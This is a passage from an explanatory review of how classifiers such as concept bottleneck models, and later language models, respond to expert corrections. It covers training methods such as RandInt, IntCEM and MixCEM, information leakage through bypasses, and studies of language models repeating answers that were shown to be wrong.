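But the design creates a training problem. Suppose p is 0.1 for a training image where the concept is present. The gradient from the species error is multiplied by p for v⁺ and by 1 − p for v⁻, so v⁺ gets a tenth of the signal and v⁻ gets nine-tenths. Training mostly adjusts v⁻, the wrong vector, until it gives the right species. These are exactly the images an expert would want to correct, but the correction would bring in v⁺, which has had little training on them.

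### RandInt

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues addressed this with RandInt, a procedure that gives the model practice with corrections during training. At each training step, RandInt independently replaces each concept's prediction p with its true value (0 or 1) with probability 0.25.

When RandInt corrects a concept that is present, p becomes 1, so the species error updates only the weights that produce v⁺, at full strength. The final layer also trains on the corrected mixture, which is the input it receives when an expert corrects the concept. The separate concept error still updates the weights that produce both v⁺ and v⁻, because the network computes p from the two together.

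With 112 concepts, RandInt corrects about 28 at every step, so the model gets plenty of practice with a quarter of them corrected and almost none with all of them corrected.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained concept embedding models with and without RandInt on CUB and CelebA. The models with RandInt gained significantly more from corrections. On CelebA they also overtook the ordinary bottleneck models once experts had set a large share of the concepts. Raising the probability of correction during training slightly lowered accuracy on uncorrected images, and the benefit levelled off at a probability of around 0.25.

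This directly tests the weak form of the claim, that practice increases a correction's effect, and supports it. But the same practice did much less for ordinary bottleneck models. RandInt slightly improved their response to corrections on CUB and worsened it on CelebA.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that RandInt acts on ordinary models like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. If the concepts don't fully determine the answer, the second network may learn to rely less on each concept, which is the opposite of what RandInt is for. Practice also has less to improve in an ordinary model, because a corrected concept is a 0 or a 1, and no gradient can pass back through a fixed number to the first network. In an embedding model, the correction brings in a vector that training can make more useful.

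### Practising a series of corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues thought RandInt didn't go far enough. It penalises a mistake equally whether the model has received one correction or twenty, so training doesn't specifically reward the model for improving as corrections accumulate. It also picks concepts at random, although in practice people would want to correct the most useful ones first. Their 2023 system, the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM), changes both the penalty and how concepts are picked.

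1. The program corrects each group of related concepts with probability 0.25, much as in RandInt.
2. It picks a number T of further corrections, at random between 1 and a maximum that grows from 2 to 6 during training.
3. A small additional network, the policy, chooses which concept to ask about. The program supplies the true value, the model updates its mixture, and the policy chooses again, until it has made T choices.
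4. The program measures the species error before and after those T corrections.

The policy learns by imitating Skyline, an ideal questioner that picks the concept whose correction would most raise the probability of the right species. Skyline can do this only when it is given the right species, as it is in training.

The two species errors enter the training score as a weighted average:

(error before + γᵀ · error after) / (1 + γᵀ)

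Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set γ to 1.1. After one correction, the second error gets 52% of the weight, and after six it gets 64%. Mistakes are therefore penalised somewhat more when the model has received more corrections. The response to corrections changed little for values of γ between 0.5 and 2, possibly because even the "before" error already includes the random corrections from the first step.

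The table gives accuracy on CUB and CelebA when the program corrects concepts in random order. "Ordinary" is the jointly trained bottleneck model described earlier, and CEM is the concept embedding model trained with RandInt.

| Concepts corrected | CUB, ordinary | CUB, CEM | CUB, IntCEM | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, CEM | CelebA, IntCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 24.2% | 31.0% | 38.1% |
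| A quarter | 83.2% | 84.1% | 88.5% | 25.2% | 33.3% | 42.3% |
| Half | 92.3% | 89.7% | 96.1% | 27.2% | 38.8% | 52.0% |
| All | 96.4% | 96.8% | 99.9% | 29.4% | 48.1% | 70.0% |

On CUB, IntCEM loses one percentage point of accuracy when nobody corrects it. With a quarter of the concepts corrected, it gains 10.5 points, compared with 5.1 for the CEM.

That difference is between two kinds of practice, since the CEM had practised too. The only model in the table without any practice is the ordinary one, and on CUB it gained 8.2 points from the first quarter of corrections, more than the CEM did. It started lower and had more to gain, but the comparison still shows how hard it is to judge the effect of practice across models with different designs.

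Part of IntCEM's larger gain may also come from making more mistakes for the expert to fix. It predicts concepts slightly less well than the CEM on CUB. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found that training the policy harder lowered accuracy when no corrections were given, and they suspect that training tolerates more errors when the model has a stronger incentive to depend on help. But extra mistakes can't explain the whole gain, because when the program corrects every concept, both models have the same concept values and IntCEM still scores 99.9% against the CEM's 96.8%.

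### Asking about the right concept

A model may also seem more responsive simply because someone chose better concepts to correct. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that choosing concepts well can reduce the error more than tenfold compared with the usual method, for the same number of corrections. With a quarter of the concepts corrected on CUB, IntCEM's accuracy is 94.1% if its own policy chooses them and 88.5% if they are chosen at random.

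The table above avoids this problem by using random corrections for every model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also ran a harder test for IntCEM, in which Skyline chose the corrections for the CEM. With three-quarters of the concepts corrected, the CEM reached 97.0%, while IntCEM reached 99.0% with random corrections. So IntCEM makes better use of the corrections it gets.

The policy might still matter during training, by giving the model more useful corrections to practise on. To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a version of IntCEM on random series of corrections, with no policy. With a quarter of the concepts corrected at random, it did as well as the full version on the bird images in CUB, at 88.5%. On the faces in CelebA it scored 33.5%, about the same as the CEM with RandInt, while the full version scored 42.3%.

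When IntCEM's training score was also added to ordinary bottleneck models, the version that passes on raw scores became more accurate after many corrections, though its results were unstable. The version that passes on probabilities didn't improve and sometimes got worse. This matches the RandInt results and suggests that practice works best when a correction supplies more than a single number.

### Corrections that affect other concepts

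In all the models discussed so far, correcting one concept leaves the others as they were. If an expert confirms that a bird has white wings, the model doesn't raise its probability of a white belly, even though the two often go together. Singhi and colleagues used simulated corrections to train a separate network to adjust the related concepts. This network can be added to an already trained classifier without changing it, and in some cases it cut the number of corrections needed to reach a given accuracy by more than 70%.

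Stochastic concept bottleneck models build these links in. They describe the concepts' scores with a multivariate normal distribution, which records how much each pair of scores tends to vary together (their covariance). When an expert moves score a, the expected value of score b moves as well:

change in b = (covariance of a and b / variance of a) × change in a

If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.5, raising the score for white wings by 2 raises the score for a white belly by 1.

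Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, added such links to a finished classifier by training a small module that predicts the covariances, without changing the classifier's existing weights. They trained one version without corrections. For the other, they corrected a random set of concepts in each training image and measured the error. They repeated this with several different sets per image and averaged the errors, which makes training steadier. The number of corrections is fixed, whereas in RandInt it varies because each concept is decided separately.

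Practising corrections raised accuracy on CUB only slightly, from 96.8% to 97.0%, averaged over the whole range from no corrections to a full set. The original classifier scored 95.5%, so most of the improvement came from the links between concepts. Uncorrected accuracy was almost the same with and without practice (68.2% and 68.4%). Practice made training take about 19 times as long (nearly four hours instead of 12 minutes).

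The small benefit is probably real, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained nine models of each kind and the results varied very little. But it hardly seems worth that drawback unless experts' time is very expensive. The researchers tested only one dataset, and practice could change only the module, so a model that practised throughout might gain more.

### When the model has another route to the answer

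Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. They added extra variables, called residuals, to a stochastic bottleneck model to carry information about the image that the concepts leave out. The residuals make the model more accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete, but they also let the final layer bypass the concepts. The covariances reduce this problem somewhat, because correcting a concept also shifts any residuals linked to it.

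Marcou and colleagues trained the model with and without an extra term in its training score. This term measures the error in the final answer after the program replaces every concept with its true value and updates the residuals to match. The idea comes from *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), which argues that a model can use information from outside its concepts and still respond to corrections, as long as its training minimises the error that remains after all the concepts are corrected.

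The clearest test used the 22-concept version of CUB. With 20 residuals, both models responded to corrections, but the one with practice responded more. With 500 residuals, the accuracy of the model without practice barely changed however many concepts the program corrected, while the practised model responded about as strongly as before. With 20 residuals and every concept corrected, the practised model classified more than 90% of the birds correctly. A simple classifier that is given only the 22 true concepts gets 85%, so the practised model must have combined the corrections with information from its residuals.

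The two models predicted concepts about equally well, so the difference lies in how they used the corrected values. Practice also didn't lower accuracy when no corrections were given. With 20 residuals, it raised that accuracy from 64.4% to 68.2% on this dataset, and it made no real difference on an animal dataset with a similarly incomplete list of concepts.

This is nearly an ideal controlled comparison, and it comes about as close as any classifier result to supporting the strong form of the claim for a particular model. However, the 500 residuals were a deliberate stress test and far more than the model needed.

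The two stochastic models also help to explain why the value of practice varies so much. In the classifier that Hoffmann and colleagues extended, the final layer receives only concepts, so a correction has to pass through weights already trained to reduce species errors. In the model with 500 residuals, ordinary training can leave the weights on concepts almost unused, because the residuals are enough to identify the bird. Practice penalises the model for getting the answer wrong when its concepts are right, which pushes it to use those weights.

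### Wrong corrections

Experts make mistakes, and a classifier that responds strongly to corrections may follow the wrong ones too. In 2022 experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues deliberately set concepts to the wrong values. Concept embedding models handled a few errors better than ordinary bottleneck models, but their accuracy fell as the number of errors grew. Even a vector for the wrong state may carry useful information about the bird, which would let the final layer compensate for some mistakes.

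IntCEM largely lost this protection. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave it wrong corrections in 2023, its accuracy dropped drastically after only a few. The drop was even worse when IntCEM's own policy chose which concepts to correct, presumably because it picks the concepts whose correct values help most, and errors in those concepts also do the most damage. They list this as a limitation and warn that their training method makes the model more receptive to any intervention, including a malicious one.

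We should expect this, because every correction in IntCEM's training was true and following all of them was the best strategy it could learn.

Practice isn't the only thing that affects how classifiers respond to corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares classifiers by how well each concept's evidence is concentrated in the right part of the network. Those that scored higher gained more from correct corrections and lost more from incorrect ones. A classifier that ignores its concepts is unaffected by either kind.

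A better classifier would weigh a correction against the image. Suppose that a model gives a concept a probability of 0.9, that this probability is accurate, and that an expert who is right 95% of the time says the concept is absent. If the expert's mistakes have nothing to do with the model's, the chance that the concept is present is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

An intervention sets the value to 0 instead, as if the expert could never be wrong. That makes little difference when the model was unsure, but it discards good evidence when the model was confident. A classifier could learn from practice how much weight to give its experts' corrections, but only if some of the practice corrections were wrong. RandInt, IntCEM and the two stochastic methods use only true values for these corrections.

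## Can a model's design replace practice?

A concept bottleneck model can respond to kinds of correction it was never trained on because its concepts are the only route from the image to the answer. This makes it the main counterexample to the strong form of the claim. But the design gives only partial protection, and engineers often weaken it by adding a bypass, because a strict bottleneck can greatly reduce accuracy.

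### How well the bottleneck works without practice

Knee X-rays test this better than bird photographs, because each X-ray has its own concept labels instead of sharing them with a whole class. Koh and colleagues' X-ray models predict ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and then a severity grade from 0 to 3. Their typical error was a little over 0.4 of a grade, and correcting only two concepts cut it to about 0.3. Jointly and sequentially trained models improved too, without practice.

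The independently trained model started slightly worse than those two (an error of 0.435, against 0.418 for both) but did best once all ten concepts were corrected, because training on true concepts amounts to practice. The other severity networks had learned from predictions, which can differ consistently from the truth. Suppose the model usually predicts 2 for narrowing that a radiologist would grade as 3. A severity network trained on those predictions learns to associate 2 with severe narrowing. When the radiologist enters 3, the network may overestimate the severity.

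Joint training can make this mismatch worse. It minimises

severity error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary classifier that can use the concept values for anything. As λ becomes very large, training approaches the sequential method. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 1 for their main X-ray model. When they lowered it to 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error.

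That model still passed every prediction through its bottleneck of ten values, but those values no longer meant what the radiologist thought they meant.

Corrections can also make a model worse without anyone intending it. Shin and colleagues trained bottleneck models on SkinCon, a collection of skin disease images, and found that corrections made jointly and sequentially trained models less accurate, whichever method they used to choose which concepts to correct. So a bottleneck can let a model use corrections without practice on one dataset but not on another.

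Smaller design choices also matter. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer severity network with a single layer, corrections became less effective even in the independently trained model, and they couldn't explain why. On the bird photographs, a joint model that passes concept probabilities to its final layer responded better to corrections than one that passes raw concept scores, but its error before correction was higher, at 22.4% compared with 19.9%.

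### Leakage

Leakage means a model's concept values carry information beyond the concepts they are supposed to represent. Values of 0.71 and 0.74 for "black wings" both mean "probably black", but the final layer can learn to treat them differently.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using small pictures of clothing. Its eight concepts include "tops", which can't separate a T-shirt from a pullover or a shirt. A classifier given the true concepts gets only 60% of the pictures right. An ordinary bottleneck model got 91%, so its concept values must have carried a lot of extra information. As more concepts were corrected, the model's accuracy fell to about 60%. The corrections were all true, but each one replaced that useful extra information with a plain label such as "top" or "not a top".

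One way to prevent leakage is to let each class depend only on the concepts relevant to it. Kalampalikis and colleagues did this, making "T-shirt", for example, depend only on "tops". This eliminated the measured leakage, but accuracy fell to 57%.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, instead penalise leakage during training. Their method tries to maximise

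I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β·I(X; C)

where X is the image, Z is the network's internal representation of it, C is the set of concepts and Y is the answer. I stands for shared information, as in the bound on robot instructions. The first two terms reward concepts that fit the internal representation and predict the answer. The last penalises concepts for carrying information about the image, with β setting the strength of the penalty.

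On the bird photographs, the penalty reduced one leakage score in a jointly trained model from 4.7 to 2.0 and raised its accuracy before correction from 70.8% to 72.7%. As Galliamov and colleagues corrected more groups of concepts, accuracy rose steadily with the penalty but fell partway through without it. IntCEM, which had already practised corrections, was one of the two models that gained most from the penalty, so practice had not removed the need to reduce leakage through the bottleneck.

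The penalty may not work for the reason Galliamov and colleagues give. The penalty should make models compress the image more, but when the researchers estimated the information in each model, the ordinary bottleneck models had compressed it more than the penalised ones. The researchers suggest that ordinary models discard useful information as well as irrelevant information.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* looks for the problem earlier in the network, in the filters that detect visual patterns. It groups similar filters and gives each model two scores between 0 and 1. Coherence is high if the filters in a group respond to the same concept. Coverage is high if most of the filters relevant to a concept are in one group. Representation integrity is the square root of the product of the two scores, so it is high only if both are high.

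On the bird photographs, an ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.50, a concept embedding model 0.36, and a bottleneck model trained to keep its filter groups separate 0.62. The model with separate groups responded more strongly to corrections than the embedding model did, but the ordinary model, despite its lower score, gained at least as much from correct ones as the model with separate groups. A strict bottleneck therefore seems to matter more here than separate filter groups, though each result comes from a single training run.

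### Adding a second route

If the concepts leave out something important, designers can give the model another source of information. A hybrid model has extra units in the bottleneck, which training can use for whatever improves its predictions. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs on the bird photographs after removing three-quarters of the concepts. An ordinary bottleneck model got 56.5% of the birds right and a hybrid model 72.1%, about the same as an unrestricted image classifier (71.4%).

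The extra units weaken corrections because they let information bypass the concepts. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a direct path from the image might carry its own version of a concept, so that nobody could cleanly change that concept alone. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues concluded that hybrid models respond too poorly to corrections to be good candidates for work with human experts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues found in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that hybrid models that had no practice did slightly worse, on average, after all 50 of their bird concepts were corrected.

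Engineers can keep the second route and still make the model rely on its concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues randomly switch off the whole second route during training, so the model often has to answer from its concepts alone. To check the effect, they estimate how much each route contributes to accuracy and calculate the concepts' share:

concept share = concept contribution / (concept contribution + second-route contribution)

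If the share is about 0, the model does not use its concepts, and correcting them has no effect. The share rose when the second route was switched off more often. On a version of the clothing pictures with a complete list of concepts, models with a higher share gained more from corrections.

This result is probably the best evidence that a change other than practice can make a model with a bypass respond to correction. The model receives no corrected concepts during training, but it learns to rely on its own predicted concepts, which makes later corrections more effective. However, Kalampalikis and colleagues did not compare the method with practice, so the result doesn't show that the two work equally well.

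Switching off the second route more often during training slightly lowered accuracy when the list of concepts was complete. With the incomplete list, the model stayed about as accurate as an unrestricted classifier even when training switched off the second route almost every time.

### Unfamiliar images

People are most likely to correct a model when it receives an image unlike those in its training, such as a noisy X-ray that a radiologist can still read. A bypass also does the most damage on such images. Even after an expert has corrected every concept, information from the bypass still reaches the final layer. That information may be unlike anything the layer received in training, and it can make the answer wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

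They tested it by adding noise to the bird photographs, changing as many as a tenth of the colour values to their maximum or minimum. The table shows accuracy with all 112 concepts available. The "post-hoc" models read their concepts from an already trained network, and one of them also has a bypass.

| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
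|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 71.0% | 98.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc, no bypass | 69.0% | 83.5% | 3.8% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc, with bypass | 71.8% | 88.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

Noise ruins the uncorrected predictions of all three models. Once every concept is corrected, the two models without a bypass do as well on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because their final layers receive the same values in both cases. The model with the bypass is still wrong on half of the noisy photographs, though the bypass appears to help slightly on clean ones.

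Concept embedding models suffer from leakage poisoning too, because the network computes each concept's two vectors from the image. Correcting the concept selects the right vector, but noise in the image has already affected it.

### A minimum standard for corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a standard called bounded intervenability. After an expert corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as an ideal classifier that knows only those concepts and never sees the image. In symbols, for every set S of corrected concepts and every source of test images,

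E_test[ m_S(x, y) ] ≥ E_real[ P(y | c_S) ]

Here m_S(x, y) is the probability that the model gives the right answer y for image x after the corrections. P(y | c_S) is the probability of y given only the true values of the corrected concepts. On the left side, E is an average over the test images, and on the right side it is an average over the real distribution of the data.

Suppose an expert confirms only that a bird has black wings, and eight equally common species have black wings. The ideal classifier gives the right species a probability of 1/8. The minimum is the average of such probabilities over all the birds, and it rises as the expert corrects more concepts.

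The standard sets a minimum accuracy but doesn't measure whether a model responds to corrections. On ordinary clothing pictures, a model that gets 92% right could ignore every correction and still beat the 60% achievable with the true concepts. The standard is useful because a model must also meet it on unfamiliar images, where one that ignores corrections would fail as soon as noise pushed its accuracy below the minimum.

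### MixCEM

MixCEM, the model that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed to meet this standard, uses less of the leaked information when it is unsure. Like a concept embedding model, it has two vectors for each concept, but it builds each vector from two parts:

vector = g + (1 − H(p)) · r(x)

The global part, g, is the same for every image. The residual part, r(x), depends on the image x and carries information that the concepts leave out. H(p) is the model's uncertainty about the concept, in bits, where p is the probability the model gives the concept. If p is 0.99, H(p) is about 0.08 and the vector keeps 92% of the residual. At 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at 0.5 it keeps none.

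This works only if unfamiliar images make the model unsure. They usually did in the bird experiments, but neural networks can be confidently wrong, so a step after training adjusts the probabilities to match how often the model is right. When an expert corrects a concept, the model switches to the right vector. The size of the residual still depends on the model's original uncertainty, so the correction doesn't restore information the model had suppressed.

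MixCEM lost little accuracy on familiar images. With the reduced set of bird concepts, it scored 74.5% without corrections, about the same as a concept embedding model (74.4%). On noisy animal photographs with only a tenth of the usual concepts, corrections put it up to 48 percentage points ahead of the concept embedding model and 41 ahead of IntCEM. Of the models with a bypass, only MixCEM usually met the minimum standard, though it fell short on one dataset and briefly on another.

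Both models it beat had practised corrections, but on familiar images. IntCEM handled noisy images better than the concept embedding model did, so its practice seems to have helped somewhat, but that practice couldn't make up for a design that let the noise through.

MixCEM doesn't show that design can replace practice, because its training includes practice with corrections. Some of this comes from RandInt, although Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that removing RandInt mattered much less than it had for concept embedding models. Even without RandInt, MixCEM practises with a full set of corrections, because its training score includes the error it makes when it receives every true concept and uses only the global vectors. MixCEM responded less well to corrections when the researchers gave this error little weight, but it still responded strongly when they kept this error and removed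 the usual penalty for predicting concepts wrongly.

So the experiment shows that one kind of practice can largely replace another. A version of MixCEM trained with neither kind would test the design better.

MixCEM also has limits that training can't easily fix. If an image is so damaged that the expert can't recognise a concept, nobody can correct that concept, and leaked information may still affect the answer. When the list of concepts is incomplete, corrections don't always restore the accuracy the model has on clean images.

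### Corrections that hurt along the way

Most experiments report what happens after an expert corrects every concept, but few experts would check them all. Verghese and colleagues therefore studied partial corrections. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

harm(S) = average error after correcting S − average error with no corrections

A positive value means true corrections made the model worse. Espinosa Zarlenga had argued earlier in 2026 that leakage can be benign if a model meets two conditions. Sufficiency requires the residual to hold all the information in the image that helps predict the answer but is missing from the concepts. Localisation requires information about each concept to be in that concept's own value, not in the residual. Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that corrections can do any amount of harm even when localisation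 holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by an arbitrarily small amount.

Suppose two bird species differ only in whether their wings are red, and a model always gets the wing colour wrong in dim photographs. Its residual records whether the photograph is dim, and its final layer has learned to reverse the wing colour when it is, so the model identifies every bird correctly. If an expert corrects the wing colour in a dim photograph, the final layer still reverses it and names the wrong species. The correction fails even though the model stores all the information in the right places.

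To see how common such harm is, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. One version trained on the error after all the concepts were corrected. With this practice, a full set of corrections slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model was worse at some point during the corrections than with no corrections.

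They then added a penalty for any simulated correction that increased the error. This cut the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4% and the average size of the worst harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Uncorrected accuracy stayed at about 78% in every version. The harm was small even before the penalty, so the 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds. It still shows that practice with a complete set of corrections doesn't fully prepare a model for receiving only a few of them.

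Partial harm was more common when the concepts left out more of what the model needed. Corrections can also hurt for reasons other than leakage. Shin and colleagues selected bird photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. Their procedure set the concepts for hidden body parts to 0, so the model treated a wing that wasn't visible as a wing that wasn't black. A way to enter "unknown" might fix this, but practice or a better bottleneck would not.

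### When is a bypass worth it?

Whether a model's design can replace practice depends mostly on how much the concepts leave out. For the clothing pictures with eight concepts, a strict bottleneck without leakage gets 57% right and can't get past 60% even with perfect corrections. With a second route, the model gets 92% right without corrections. It would make little sense to give up 32 percentage points of accuracy so that an expert has more influence on a worse answer.

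The case for a bypass is much weaker for birds with all 112 concepts. The ordinary bottleneck model starts at 71.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a concept embedding model, but reaches 98.0% with a full set of corrections, whether or not the photographs are noisy. It is the better choice if experts will check many of the concepts or if the images may differ from those in training. The concept embedding model's extra 5.7 points have no drawback if nobody will correct the model.

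Medical images are probably closer to the clothing example than to the birds. Even with every concept corrected, Shin and colleagues measured an error of about 29% on the skin images, compared with 0% on the birds. A hospital would therefore have good reason to want a bypass, but also to worry about unfamiliar images. It makes sense to limit the bypass, as MixCEM does, and to train the model on partial corrections.

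## Do language models act on corrections to their answers and reasoning?

Language models often act on corrections to their answers, but they also repeat answers that the user has just shown to be wrong. This happens partly because the model can bypass the correction by copying its earlier answer from the conversation.

### Ten rounds of help

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models about as much help as possible without revealing the answer. When a "solver" model got a question wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake with access to the correct answer and, on some tests, a full worked solution. A filter blanked out the final answer if the explanation contained it. The solver then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and their feedback in the conversation, for up to ten rounds.

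The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. They all date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current models.

With the feedback, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. This was 26.7 percentage points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Both versions allowed ten rounds, so the improvement came from the content of the feedback and not from extra guesses.

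Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below a target that Jiang and colleagues set for each test. The target is the accuracy of an ideal solver that uses all the feedback, with an allowance for feedback that was itself faulty. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15 to 25 points below it on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. (AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the first gap is about five to eight problems.)

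The results are most striking on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each question has four options and the solver gets ten attempts, so a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would always find the right one. Instead, the solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options, and the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why.

Another language model, o4-mini, then sorted the questions that the two Claude solvers never got right. It labeled between 63% and 100% of them, depending on the test, as "feedback resistance", and attributed most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. But the scheme had no category for a solver that understood the feedback and tried to follow it but couldn't. o4-mini labeled every unsolved AIME problem as resistance, even though we would most expect a good hint to be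 insufficient on hard competition problems like these.

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures and mostly ruled out possible explanations. A solver's confidence in its first answer, measured by the average probability it gave to its own words, didn't predict whether it would end up right. Neither did the number of reasoning steps a question needs or the subject's popularity on Wikipedia, which is a rough guide to how often the solver had seen it in training. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a shared set of impossible questions can't explain the failures. These are only correlations, though, and they didn't try training the solvers to use feedback, so lack of practice remains a possible cause.

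### When a clue rules out the last answer

Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) studied a gentler kind of correction in *The Cost of Conversation*. A user shows a model a short video and asks, for example, "Which object in this video am I thinking of?" The user then gives two to seven true clues, such as "It collides with something blue", which together identify one answer. The model either receives all the clues at once or receives one per message and replies after each. It can see the video throughout.

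Across 18 models, accuracy averaged 39.3% when the clues came one at a time, compared with 50.0% when they came in a single list.

In conversations with seven clues, 87% of the models' first replies named a specific answer, although several candidates usually still fitted. A later clue often contradicts that guess, and then it works as a correction even though the user never says the model was wrong. Suresh and colleagues identified every turn where a new clue ruled out an answer that had fitted all the earlier ones. The table shows what some of the models did next.

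| Model | Repeated the refuted answer | Changed to an answer that fits the clues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.2% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.5% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.5% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.4% | 38.9% |
| o3 | 22.4% | 52.1% |
| Grok-4.3 | 20.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 14.7% | 53.8% |

The 14 open models, whose weights anyone can download, repeated the refuted answer in 29% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. The four commercial models did so in 15% to 29% of cases. In the remaining cases, the models dropped the refuted answer but didn't find one that fitted.

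These rates are probably a poor guide to the newest models. Suresh and colleagues ran their tests in November 2026, but they used a March version of GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. That setting may matter a lot, because GPT-5.4's accuracy was 19.0 points lower when the clues came one at a time than on single messages, while o3, a reasoning model about a year older, lost only 6.3 points.

Models also seem less likely to abandon a wrong answer the more times they have repeated it. They abandoned a wrong answer on the next turn 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after giving it four or more times in a row. Hard questions would produce long runs of wrong answers even if repetition had no effect, so this pattern can't show that repetition itself is the cause.

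### Deleting the model's own replies

Suresh and colleagues took recorded conversations and deleted everything the model had written, but kept the video and all the user's messages. They then had the model answer the final message again. Accuracy rose in all six models they tried, by 2.4 to 12.1 points.

They compared this with an explicit correction. If the model had given a wrong answer, the user said so just before the final clue and asked it to revise. The table gives accuracy on 150 questions for the first three models and 100 for the last.

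| Model | Original conversation | User says the answer is wrong | Model's replies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 28.7% | 40.0% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 15.0% | 16.0% | 37.0% |

For the first three models, explicit correction and deleting the model's replies worked about equally well, though 150 questions are too few to detect a small difference. That is a poor result for explicit correction, because it requires the user to know which answers were wrong, while deleting replies does not. LLaVA's more dramatic result is weak evidence, because removing its replies gained it only about 2 points in the main test of 3,218 questions.

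Deleting the model's own text leaves the user's messages unchanged, so it doesn't make the user more believable, and it adds no information about the problem. When deletion turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model could evidently solve the problem without trusting the user more. For those questions, the model's own text explains the wrong answer better than inability or doubt about the user does.

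Suresh and colleagues also tested which part of that text lowers accuracy. When they replaced every reply with "Noted.", four of the six models improved. When they instead replaced each reply with a bare statement of its answer, accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of its level in the original conversation. The stated answer therefore seems to matter much more than the prose around it.

It also doesn't seem to matter much whether the model wrote the earlier answer itself. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the conversation, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 44.6% to 15.7%, though GPT-4.1's fell only from 48.2% to 46.0%. When they pasted the whole conversation into a single message, four of the six models did about as badly as before. This looks like a tendency to copy whatever answer is already in the conversation, so "attachment" is a slightly misleading word for it.

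The copying acts as a bypass, making the models rely less on the video. Suresh and colleagues greyed out the frames that supported the right answer, and compared the drop in score with the drop from greying out the same number of other frames. When all the clues came in one message, losing the supporting frames lowered seven models' scores by an average of 15.0 points more than losing other frames. The difference was only 5.7 points when the conversation included the models' earlier replies, and it rose to 13.7 when those replies were deleted.

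The effect also occurs outside video. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, split 48 mathematics problems into pieces and gave models one piece per message. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 problems with its own replies in the conversation and 43 without them. Mistral-7B solved 3 with them and 17 without. Llama 4 Scout solved 41 with them and 46 without, a difference that could be chance. Mistral had replied to earlier messages that it needed more information, and it tended to repeat that reply after the last piece arrived, so it mostly wasn't defending a wrong answer.

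Deleting replies also makes the conversation shorter and moves the remaining messages closer together, so Şenol doesn't attribute the whole effect to what the replies contained. Suresh and colleagues partly controlled for this by hiding the replies while keeping the rest of the text at its original positions, and the gains were similar. *Feedback That Backfires* reports a similar effect in small agents, which repeat failed tool calls mainly because the text of the call is still in their context.

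Deleting a model's earlier replies doesn't always help, because some requests depend on them. For example, a model asked to shorten its second paragraph needs to see the original. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that models in ordinary conversations often, but not always, do about as well without their earlier replies. Telling a model to ignore its earlier answers didn't help in 300 conversations with Qwen3-VL-8B, where accuracy was 58.0% without the instruction and 54.7% with it.

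### Correcting the reasoning

People can also correct the reasoning behind an answer. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 open models write out an intermediate structure, such as a marking rubric, and then make a decision that should follow from it by a fixed rule. The researchers edited the structure and had the model continue from there. This resembles correcting a concept in a bottleneck model, except that the language model can still read the original question and answer it without using the structure.

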